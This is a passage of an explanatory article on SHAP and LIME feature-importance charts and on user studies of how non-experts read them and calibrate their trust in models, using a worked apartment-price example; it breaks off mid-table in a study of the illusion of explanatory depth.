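# How non-experts read feature-importance charts, and when those charts mislead their trust in AI

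## Feature-importance scores, the charts that show them, and how understanding and trust are measured

A feature-importance score, also called an attribution, measures how much one input, or feature, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The features might be floor area and the number of bathrooms for a model that prices flats, the words of a message for a spam filter, or the patches of a photograph for an image classifier. Models that predict well often combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, so software calculates the scores afterwards and draws them as a chart.

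Many people who look at these charts have no training in machine learning. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses such a chart to compare houses or decide how much to bid.

Researchers hoped from early on that such charts would help people judge how far to trust a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 percent accuracy on examples held back for testing. The scores showed that its predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either belief. Anyone who saw that chart had good reason to doubt the classifier despite its accuracy. But a chart can help like this only if the score reflects what the model does, the chart conveys the score, and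 the reader understands the chart without reading more into it than it shows, then acts on it sensibly.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at a score

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods that give local explanations, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper, needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has flu. LIME makes many altered copies of the record with some entries missing, runs the model on each copy, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, and the weights are the scores. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For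 a photograph, the altered copies have some patches greyed out. The simple model only has to match the complicated one near this patient or photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that even this may be impossible with a weighted sum if the complicated model is highly non-linear close to the case.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction. That average, called the base value, is the best guess when nothing is known about the case. SHAP reveals the features one by one and records how much the expected prediction changes each time.

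The order of revealing can matter. Take a model that adds 100,000 dollars to the price only if a flat has both a lift and a top-floor position, and compare such a flat with one that has neither. Reveal the lift first and nothing happens; the top floor then collects the whole 100,000. In the opposite order the lift collects it. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each feature gets 50,000. In general, for a model with M features,

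contribution of feature i = the sum, over every set S of other features, of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected prediction once the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

The result has a property that several of the charts depend on, additivity:

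prediction = base value + the sum of all contributions

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among features meets three conditions. The scores, together with a baseline value, must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's score must not fall. LIME with its usual settings doesn't guarantee these conditions, so its weights may not add up to the prediction.

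### The price of one flat

One example is a small model of New York apartment prices, built for an experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The model multiplies the number of bathrooms by 350,000 dollars, adds 1,000 dollars per square foot, and subtracts 260,000 dollars. If the averages were 1.5 bathrooms and 1,000 square feet (invented figures), the base value would be 525,000 + 1,000,000 − 260,000 = 1,265,000 dollars.

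One flat has 3 bathrooms and 726 square feet. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, and with features that vary independently of each other, the SHAP contribution is simply the weight times the distance from the average:

- bathrooms: 350,000 × (3 − 1.5) = +525,000
- floor area: 1,000 × (726 − 1,000) = −274,000

Add both to the base value and the result is 1,516,000, which is also what the price formula gives directly.

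Floor area has a negative contribution here even though the model predicts a higher price for each extra square foot. The contribution is negative because this flat is smaller than the average in the comparison group. If that average were 700 square feet, the base value would drop to 965,000 and floor area would contribute +26,000, although the flat, the model and the prediction would be the same.

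A LIME-style score would be different again. Collaris and colleagues interpret LIME's weights as rates of change, which for this model are the two numbers in the price formula, 350,000 per bathroom and 1,000 per square foot. Both are positive, so two methods can give floor area opposite signs for the same flat without either being wrong.

Independence between features is also an assumption. Flats with three bathrooms are usually large, so knowing the number of bathrooms changes the floor area one would expect. A version of SHAP that accounts for this divides the price differently from one that does not. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, therefore regard a Shapley value as underdetermined until the researcher states which version produced it. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison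 of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, though they add that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. Charts seldom include a note about these assumptions or disagreements.

### What the charts look like

A **bar chart** gives each feature one bar, starting from a zero line. For the flat, the bathroom bar runs 525,000 to the right and the floor-area bar 274,000 to the left. SHAP's software prints the flat's values, 3 and 726, in grey beside the feature names. The bars don't show the base value (1,265,000) or the prediction (1,516,000), so a reader who wants to work out the prediction has to find the base value elsewhere.

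The same software also draws a global bar chart, which looks similar but means something different. Each bar shows the average size of a feature's contributions over many cases, ignoring their signs. If the example included a second flat with one bathroom and a bathroom contribution of −175,000, the global bar for bathrooms would be 350,000 long, the mean of 525,000 and 175,000. The bar would not show that bathrooms raised one price and lowered the other.

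A **waterfall plot** places the bars end to end, so that each begins where the last one stopped. SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot* describes a layout with the base value at the bottom, where red bars raise the running total and blue bars lower it. The smallest contributions come first. For the flat, a blue floor-area bar lowers the total from 1,265,000 to 991,000, and the red bathroom bar above it raises the total to 1,516,000. When there are many features, the plot by default merges the least important ones into a single row to keep the total at ten rows.

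The units are easy to misread. For some models that sort cases into two classes, the software by default draws contributions in log-odds, a scale on which zero means an even chance. A bar of length 1 therefore doesn't represent a fixed change in probability, such as one percentage point.

A **force plot**, which the SHAP documentation calls an additive force layout, puts everything on one horizontal line, with the base value as the reference point. Contributions that raise the prediction sit to the left of the prediction and point right, while those that lower it sit to the right and point left, so the two groups meet at the prediction. For the flat, a red segment runs from 991,000 to 1,516,000 and a blue one from 1,516,000 to 1,790,000, with the base value of 1,265,000 marked partway along the red. To check the addition, a reader must subtract the length of the blue segment from that of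 the red, which gives 251,000, and then recognise this as the distance from the base value to the prediction. A separate experimental literature examines how accurately people read each of these designs.

A **saliency map** colours the model's input. The flat model has no text or picture to colour, but a map for a model that used the advertisement's text might show "three bathrooms" in strong red and "726 square feet" in paler blue. On a photograph, the colour covers the regions with the highest scores. Readers see a location and a rough intensity, but usually no number. Some versions show only the evidence for a label. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out everything except the patches that counted in the label's favour.

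Many saliency maps take their scores from the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. These scores can badly understate a feature's importance. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. The curve is nearly flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034, so the feature would appear nearly colourless even though it produced the whole output.

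### What the scores leave open

A score describes a model's arithmetic, and the prediction that arithmetic produces may be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the example flat, with three bathrooms and one bedroom, because their models overprice it by not accounting for the ratio between the two. The contributions still add up exactly to the predicted price of 1,516,000, as they would for an ordinary flat with a sensible price, so a reader can only catch the error by knowing something about flats.

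The scores also don't identify what causes the outcome in the world. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, shows this with simulated customers, for whom every true effect is known. The article's model predicts who will renew a subscription. According to the SHAP scores, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely. Reports and renewals rise together because people who need the product use it heavily, run into more bugs, are more likely to report them, and renew anyway. This correlation is useful for predicting revenue, but adding bugs would reduce renewals.

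The scores also do not tell the reader what would happen if a feature changed, even to the model's own prediction. Sarpong and Commey list several claims from published applied papers that attribution cannot support without strong extra assumptions, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. In the flat model, one more bathroom adds 350,000, while the bathroom score is 525,000. One more square foot adds 1,000, while the floor-area score is minus 274,000. These rates are constant, so someone could look them up, but with a more complicated model a single chart may not show even the direction of the change. SHAP's waterfall example comes from a model that predicts whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars, and a capital gain of 2,174 dollars pulls the prediction sharply down for one individual. A separate plot of many people shows that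 low gains predict a high income less well than no gain at all. A reader could not work this out from the waterfall, and might infer from it that a smaller gain would help. LIME's weights are rates of change, so they come closer to answering this kind of question, but only for small changes near the case.

### Measuring whether people understand

Experimenters have several ways to test what a reader got from a chart, and results from one do not carry over to another.

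The most direct way to measure comprehension is a quiz, which tests whether people can correctly answer questions about what the display shows or what the model does. Collaris and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether people understood the size and direction of each feature's effect, and that the contributions add up. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people explanations of loan decisions and asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which factors pushed towards yes or no. They cite a count in which only 22 percent of explanation tools came with a user study that measured comprehension.

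Simulation is a harder test, in which the participant sees a new case and guesses what the model will predict. In the flat-price experiments, the error was the absolute difference between the guess and the model's price, so someone who expected 1,300,000 for the example flat would have an error of 216,000. A person could get a perfect score on a quiz about the SHAP bar chart and still guess badly, because they can't tell from a bar of +525,000 that the model adds 350,000 per bathroom unless they also know the average number of bathrooms.

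The third measure is self-rated understanding, which is how well people think they understood the model or how easy they found it. It takes little effort to collect. Kaufman and colleagues called it perceived comprehension and kept it separate from their quiz score, which is good practice because a chart can make people feel informed without improving their understanding.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

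Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Kaufman and colleagues had people rate on a six-point scale how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for others, and whether they thought it was accurate. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies that measured reliance on AI advice and warn against treating trust and reliance as interchangeable. People may express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them, and they may have to rely on a system they don't much like. In a small example of this difference from 2018, participants in the first apartment-price experiment said they had more confidence in a visible two-feature formula than in a hidden eight-feature model, but they followed both equally closely.

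Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a user makes ten yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that errs in four of them:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (6 cases) | 5 | 1 |
| Model wrong (4 cases) | 3 | 1 |

The overreliance rate is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, and the underreliance rate is 1 out of 6, or about 17 percent. The user agreed with the model in eight of ten cases, but the agreement rate alone does not measure whether agreeing was wise. The user made six correct decisions, as many as the model would have made alone.

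Even the 75 percent is ambiguous. In two of those three cases, the user may have chosen the same wrong answer before seeing any advice, which would mean the model misled the user only once. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a decision both before and after the advice. An approach from 2023 counts only the cases in which the person and the model disagreed at first. Here, that would leave two cases in which the user was initially right and the model was wrong. The user kept the right answer in one and switched to the model's answer in the other.

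Price estimates need a different measure, because a person can follow advice partway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured deviation, the distance between the model's price and the person's final estimate. In one experiment they also used weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their first estimate toward the model's price, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 1,000,000 for the example flat, sees the model's price of 1,516,000 and settles on 1,258,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, though a lower weight would have been better for that flat.

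Whether a high trust rating is good or bad therefore depends on the model. A person who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right 95 times in 100 will make five mistakes. Few people could do better unaided, even though this person's overreliance rate is 100 percent. Accepting every recommendation from the model in the table leads to four mistakes in ten. Researchers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the quality of the model. The idea comes from older work on industrial automation, which *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes as trying to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. In that work, trust counts as appropriate if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

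Calibration can refer to trust in the model overall or in a single prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar distinction between trusting a model enough to deploy it and trusting one prediction enough to act on it. A buyer might reasonably trust the model for ordinary flats but distrust it for the one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom.

To test calibration, an experimenter has to vary how good the model is and see whether trust or reliance changes with it. An experimenter who tests only one model and finds that a chart raised trust by half a point cannot tell whether the increase was deserved. Sometimes a drop in trust is the better result. Kaufman and colleagues used biased models, and the people who understood those models better trusted them less.

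## How accurately non-experts read bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

SHAP's bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots are widely used, but Collaris and colleagues knew of no formal test of them with people outside AI, so they ran two experiments with 546 participants in total. Most participants could identify the most important feature. They did much worse on questions about the direction of an effect or adding effects together, and the more elaborate charts helped little or not at all.

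### Three charts and nine questions

The model in these experiments predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. Collaris and colleagues picked two houses at random and drew the SHAP contributions for each in all three chart types, staying close to SHAP's defaults. Each participant answered questions about one house using one chart type, then about the other house using a different type. The researchers varied the order so they could compare the charts people saw first and check whether practice with one chart carried over to the next.

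Each chart had nine questions. Two were about ranking, such as which feature contributed most. Four were about direction, such as which features had a positive or negative effect on the predicted price. The other three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

The first experiment had 267 participants, not counting those who failed the attention checks. The percentages below are the approximate chances that a typical participant answered correctly, averaged over first and second charts. They are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

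| | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Some of the direction questions required more than telling a bar pointing left from one pointing right, so the low scores don't mean that most people failed to do that. One asked which features would raise the price if the model ignored them, so the reader had to look for negative contributions. Another had "You cannot tell" as its correct answer, and hardly anyone chose it. One of the additivity questions was also unusually hard, because it asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount. Collaris and colleagues calculated that 52 percent would have got it right if the set didn't have to be the smallest. Leaving out the two hardest questions did not change the comparison between the charts.

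People read bar charts and waterfall plots about equally accurately. On the first chart each person saw, the researchers found no significant difference between the two, even on additivity, which the waterfall plot emphasises. People read direction and additivity slightly more accurately from waterfall plots when those came second. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small advantage for either chart.

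Overall, force plots lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points compared with bar charts, mainly among people who saw the force plot first. The gap faded when the force plot came second, most clearly on the additivity questions. These people had already worked through a bar chart or a waterfall plot, which may have taught them what to look for. People also took longer to answer the ranking questions with a force plot and rated it as less informative.

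It isn't clear why participants struggled with the force plot. It lines the features up horizontally, while bar charts and waterfall plots list them vertically. The difficulty may have come from this layout rather than from the idea of contributions pushing against each other, and Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether some odd design choices explained the results. They made the waterfall plot run from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where the other charts have them, then gave the new versions to 279 other people. Neither redesign helped notably. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller than in the first experiment, but the statistical evidence for an improvement was weak.

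Surprisingly, people who described themselves as used to working with graphs did no better than others on any type of chart. In the combined data, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse. Collaris and colleagues advise avoiding force plots and tentatively recommend bar charts, and they conclude that this advice applies whatever a reader's skills. That conclusion is a bit stronger than their evidence, because they admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree and measured skill by self-report, with statements such as "I have graphed a lot of data in the past." A test of actual graph reading might have separated people better.

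The experiments also covered only one task, predicting a price. The researchers expect similar results for models that sort cases into classes, but did not check. (SHAP waterfall and force plots were also among the six displays of loan decisions in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*.)

### Why a fuller chart need not tell people more

The waterfall plot is designed to show addition, but it did not clearly help people add, perhaps because a bar chart already contains most of what they needed. For the New York flat, a reader can add the bathroom and floor-area bars without knowing the base value or the prediction. In a waterfall plot with 12 features, those two bars may sit several rows apart, and the reader still has to do the same sum. The waterfall plot also shows the path from the base value to the prediction, which matters only to someone who wants to know how the whole prediction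 came about.

The layout that shows this path may also make individual bars harder to compare. In a 1984 experiment, Cleveland and McGill asked people to estimate one bar's length as a proportion of another's. According to the summary in *Du Bois Wrapped Bar Chart* (2020), people were less accurate with stacked bars than with ordinary ones, and their accuracy fell as the space between the bars grew. Heer and Bostock repeated the experiments with online participants in 2010, and the ranking of chart types by accuracy largely held. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) calls that ranking a fundamental finding of visualization research, although it mainly argues that researchers should stop running such studies and model charts as images instead.

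Readers can compare the bars in a SHAP bar chart by looking at where they end, because the bars share a starting point. They can't do this in a waterfall plot or in a force plot, which is much like a stacked bar. This could partly explain why people ranked features poorly with force plots, but it can't fully explain it, because they ranked features just as well with waterfall plots as with bar charts. A waterfall plot sorts its rows by the size of the contribution, so perhaps people relied on the order and hardly needed to compare lengths.

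Collaris and colleagues suggest another reason: the effort of taking in the extra information cancels out its benefit. They did not measure effort directly. Response times differed only slightly between the charts, so they offer little support for the idea in the case of the waterfall plot.

More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a pilot study reported in *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025), 11 people with a mathematical or similar background diagnosed patients using SHAP charts. To stop them from drawing on their knowledge of diabetes, Cunha told them the patients were extraterrestrials with an unknown disease. People with waterfall plots got 25 percent of cases right, while those with bar charts got 41 percent. Yet the waterfall group reported low confidence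 in only 17 percent of their answers, compared with 36 percent for the bar chart group. The study had only three or four people per chart and found no significant differences in accuracy, so it is little more than a reason to test the question properly.

Cunha then asked three visualization researchers to design something better. Their set of four charts showed the SHAP contributions, how common the applicant's values were, and where the model tended to be right or wrong. Fifteen people tried to predict a loan model's decisions, first without these charts and then with them. Their success rate went from 23 to 28 percent, which was not a significant change, and both figures are below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The three researchers who had designed the charts improved the most.

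Even so, 57 percent of respondents found the new set more understandable than SHAP's own charts, and only 29 percent found it less so. Some also complained that the colours were unclear and that features appeared in a different order from one chart to the next. A reader following one feature through four charts has to find it again each time and check whether red still means the same thing. This can make the set hard to use even if each chart is reasonable by itself.

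*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) hypothesises that heatmaps give people a stronger sense of gaining information than bar charts do, even when both show the same information. The paper also warns of a known bias in which people tend to regard values inside a bar as more likely than values the same distance beyond its end. To counter this, it proposes filling the rest of each bar's track with a second colour. Saliency maps, whose patches of colour vary in size, raise further problems.

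### Axes, value ranges and units

Some mistakes come from details that a designer might consider minor. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices, using SHAP for 22 people and LIME for 24. All had experience in machine learning or data science, but 34 were new to explanation tools. People without such training are unlikely to find the same charts easier.

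The SHAP users had trouble with the scale, which the software fits to the contributions in each chart. The largest bar is therefore long even if its contribution is tiny. If the top feature adds 0.30 to the probability of a low price for one home and 0.03 for another, the two bars can be equally long, and readers can see the tenfold difference only by checking the numbers on the axis. Eight participants said that the inconsistent scaling had fooled them and that they had needed extra time to find the real contributions.

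Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale. This would help people compare one home with another, but it would make all the bars for the second home very short. *Du Bois Wrapped Bar Chart* also summarises follow-up work on the Cleveland and McGill experiment, which found that short bars are harder to compare. A designer therefore has to decide whether readers mainly need to compare features within one case or the same feature across cases.

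LIME's display confused people in another way, because it groups a feature's values into ranges and scores the range that the case falls in. One home might be classified as low-price because feature F1 was between 0.26 and 0.36, and another because F1 was below 0.26. Participants wondered how both could be reasons for the same result. The two reasons are compatible because the homes have different values and LIME fits a new simple model for each, but the display doesn't show this. The ranges also had an advantage. When Jalali and colleagues asked what the model would predict from F1 alone, LIME users answered correctly more often than SHAP users, who struggled to find a threshold in their charts.

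The participants were poor judges of their own progress. When Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which of two test cases had been harder, 15 named the first, although none of the 15 had answered the questions about the second case correctly. One explained that by the second case it was clear how to use the charts.

Non-experts also struggle with units. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students on explanations of a tool that predicts cancer risk. 72 percent of the public and 86 percent of the students identified the most important feature for at least three of four patients. But when asked which of four descriptions correctly explained a feature's percentage, both groups did about as well on SHAP charts as if they had guessed. Some people who had roughly the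 right idea may not have recognised the correct description, because it was rather obscure, with a "representative importance" based on "different configurations of values for other features".

But the public did no better than chance with a simpler method either, and only about four in ten of the students' answers were correct. In this method, a feature's percentage is the change in predicted risk if that feature alone returned to a healthy baseline value. One invented patient had a predicted risk of 31.9 percent. Her explanation listed 30.8 percent for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for her age, 22.1 for indigestion and smaller figures for three other features. These add up to about 108 percent, which makes no sense if they are read as shares of her risk, one of the wrong answer choices. The figures overlap because removing any one of several risk factors would lower the prediction a good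 deal, and the method counts each drop in full.

Units also confused some professionals in more recent interviews, even though the charts were popular. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed three kinds of explanation to 15 German heart specialists and other clinical staff, using a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and many said its bars and colours gave a quick overview. Several nevertheless found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but they asked for opinions after a short introduction and did not test understanding, so they could not tell whether people then read the chart correctly.

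In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), practitioners without a background in SHAP found the raw values unhelpful, and the developers removed them. The practitioners preferred rounded figures and familiar quantities, such as a machine's speed as a percentage of its maximum. Laypeople in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) said they understood SHAP charts better with a written explanation tailored to the context, though this too was self-reported rather than tested.

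The meaning of the colours can also be unclear. Collaris and colleagues point out that SHAP uses red for increases and blue for decreases, the opposite of many chart colour schemes, and suspect that this causes mistakes. Red seems natural for a factor that raises a patient's risk of cancer, but less natural for one that raises the price of a flat, such as a third bathroom.

### What would happen if a feature increased

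The most revealing mistake in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues was to read SHAP contributions as showing how a prediction would respond to a change in a feature. One question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. Participants could answer that the price would rise, fall or stay the same, or that they could not tell. Ninety-one percent said that it would rise or fall, but the correct answer was that they could not tell, because SHAP contributions do not contain that information. With the New York flat, for instance, a reader who went by the negative floor-area bar would expect extra space to lower the price, when it raises it.

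Collaris and colleagues think that people filled the gap with common sense, such as the assumption that house prices fall when crime rises. Earlier work by Jalali and colleagues gives this some support. In a trial run, they noticed that people read their own ideas about names like "crime rate" into the explanations, so they replaced the names with F1 to F5 for the main study. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi likewise found in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) that people mostly read correctly what an explanation contained, but often made up plausible answers when it lacked the information they wanted.

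The 91 percent figure is the share of people who drew a conclusion that the chart could not support, but some of those conclusions may have been true of the model. Someone who relied on common sense about the flat's floor area would have got the direction right. The quiz may also have encouraged people to give a definite answer, since they could answer the other eight questions from the chart and had little reason to expect an exception.

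Still, a lucky guess about what a chart means is of little use for judging the model. People look at these charts partly to find out whether the model has learned something strange, and those who fill the gaps with what they already believe will tend to assume the model behaves sensibly when it may not. Professional knowledge does not reliably prevent this. In the interviews by Haas and colleagues, one clinician was pleased that the blood marker a specialist would expect had the most weight in the chart. Another would have used the chart to help decide medication doses, although a large contribution from a blood value does not show that changing it would lower the predicted risk, let alone help the patient.

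## What readers infer that the chart does not say

People who look at a feature-importance chart usually want to know more than it shows. They may want to know how the prediction would change if a feature changed, what causes the outcome in the world, or how the model behaves in general. A chart of contributions to one prediction contains none of this information, but many readers think they have learned it from the chart.

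### What would happen if a feature changed

The floor-area bar for the New York flat is −274,000 dollars, but adding floor area would raise the predicted price. If the flat grew by 100 square feet, from 726 to 826, the model would predict a price 100,000 dollars higher, and the bar would shrink to −174,000 dollars. A reader could easily infer from the negative bar that more floor area would lower the price further.

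For a model that is a plain weighted sum, with features that vary independently, the bar and the effect of a change follow different formulas:

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

change in prediction = weight × change in value

Only the contribution depends on the average, which is why the floor-area bar can be negative although the weight is +1,000.

In such a model, the sign of a bar therefore matches the direction of the effect only when the feature's value is above average, whether the weight is positive or negative. If crime lowers house prices, a house in an unusually safe area gets a positive bar for crime, and a reader could wrongly conclude that more crime would raise its price. If half of all flats are smaller than average, a reader who judges the effect of floor area by the sign of its bar will be wrong about half of them.

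The length of the bar also doesn't show how much the price would change with floor area. A flat of exactly 1,000 square feet, the average, would have a floor-area bar of zero, but another 100 square feet would add 100,000 dollars. A reader who knew the average could divide the bar's −274,000 dollars by the flat's difference from the average, −274 square feet, to get 1,000 dollars per square foot. This works only if the model is a plain weighted sum. In a model with curves or thresholds, the result would be a rough average that might not apply near this flat's size.

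Readers here are assuming what Collaris and colleagues call actionability, which means that a small change to an important feature will move the prediction. Some displays are designed to show such changes. The ceteris-paribus plot, one of the six displays in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, shows how the prediction changes as one feature changes and the others stay the same. For the flat's floor area, the plot would be a straight line rising by 100,000 dollars for every 100 square feet.

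### Understanding a chart without seeing its limits

On one quiz question in the house-price experiments by Collaris and colleagues, 91 percent of answers named a direction that the chart did not show. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) built an entire experiment around questions of this type in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They distinguished explicated information, which an explanation conveys, from unspecified information, which is relevant but impossible to work out from the explanation.

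Their 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79 percent reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a global bar chart of feature importance
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes with two of the features
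- a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would lead to a different prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

Every explanation came with a new disease and a new patient, so that participants could not combine what they had learned. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, only one of which could be settled from the explanation. With the bar chart, for example, they could check whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how important each feature was but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

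| | Correct about what the explanation showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so people did worse than chance at recognising what the bar chart left out. Those who accepted the unsupported statement about the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw that they could not tell. The models being explained were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were accurate, so faulty scores did not cause these mistakes.

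Xuan and colleagues' experiment clearly shows that people can read a bar chart correctly and still miss its limits, but not that reading it well makes them more likely to do so. The paper concludes that the explanations people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most, and the percentages fit that conclusion. But on the unsupported statements, people shown the bar chart or the decision surface did not do significantly worse than people shown the model itself. Only the counterfactual group clearly differed, and it did better. The people who best understood what the explanations showed also did not accept more of the unsupported statements. The statements differed between formats too, and some may have been easier to believe than others. Many people already believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and they may have answered from that belief.

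### What causes the outcome in the world

A reader can correctly predict how the model would respond to a change and still be wrong about what that change would do in the world. One more bathroom would raise the model's predicted price for the flat by 350,000 dollars. Building one would raise the sale price by that much only if buyers pay for the bathroom itself, rather than for the kind of building that tends to have flats with many bathrooms. Similarly, customers who report bugs can be more likely to renew a subscription even though bugs drive customers away.

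In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues showed how easily people overlook this gap. They gave 11 data scientists a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, along with charts explaining the model. For one in ten of the high earners, they had replaced the real age with 38, the average, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. The model learned that people aged 38 were especially likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

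Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about the spike. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test, got a result that agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The results agreed because the test used the same altered data. The charts correctly showed that the model treated 38 as special, but the data scientists mistook this for a fact about people's incomes.

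Some readers find a causal story in a chart even when the chart is wrong. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. One of these participants still explained a high income by the person's education, full-time job, marriage and race, and said this made "actual sense". Another participant, who saw the correct charts, thought widowed people would earn more because they were more likely to inherit. On average, the rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use.

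The scores also depend on how an analyst codes the data, which measures of cause should not. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that common choices, such as grouping ages into ranges or how race is encoded, can change a feature's SHAP importance. They warn that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. Kaur and colleagues had deliberately created a simpler version of the problem by including education twice, as a category and as a number. This can split the importance between two bars and make each look minor. Three of the 11 data scientists noticed. A reader who took the bars as causes might conclude from the split that education matters less.

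### How the model behaves in general

Explanations of a few cases can also give a false picture of the whole model. In the model that adds 100,000 dollars only for a lift and a top-floor position together, SHAP attributes 50,000 of that to the lift. The chart for the top-floor flat doesn't show that this contribution depends on the floor, so readers could naturally infer that the model adds 50,000 for any lift, even though it adds nothing for one in a ground-floor flat.

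This can produce a kind of overconfidence that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more depth than they do. Rozenblit and Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena. The ratings fell after people tried to explain these or apply what they knew. One likely cause is that people confuse knowing the names of the parts with knowing how the parts work together. Someone who can name a bicycle's pedals, chain and gears may not realize that they don't know how these connect until they are asked to explain it.

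Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that SHAP would have the same effect, because readers learn the features' names and contributions but not how the features interact. They asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A model predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment, and a table showed 16 loan requests with the cells coloured by SHAP contribution. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points from the base value of 32 percent. People could also see predictions for other requests or for borrowers they made up.

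Forty participants did this in a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they understood the effects of individual values and how these interact.

| Average rating | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
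|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
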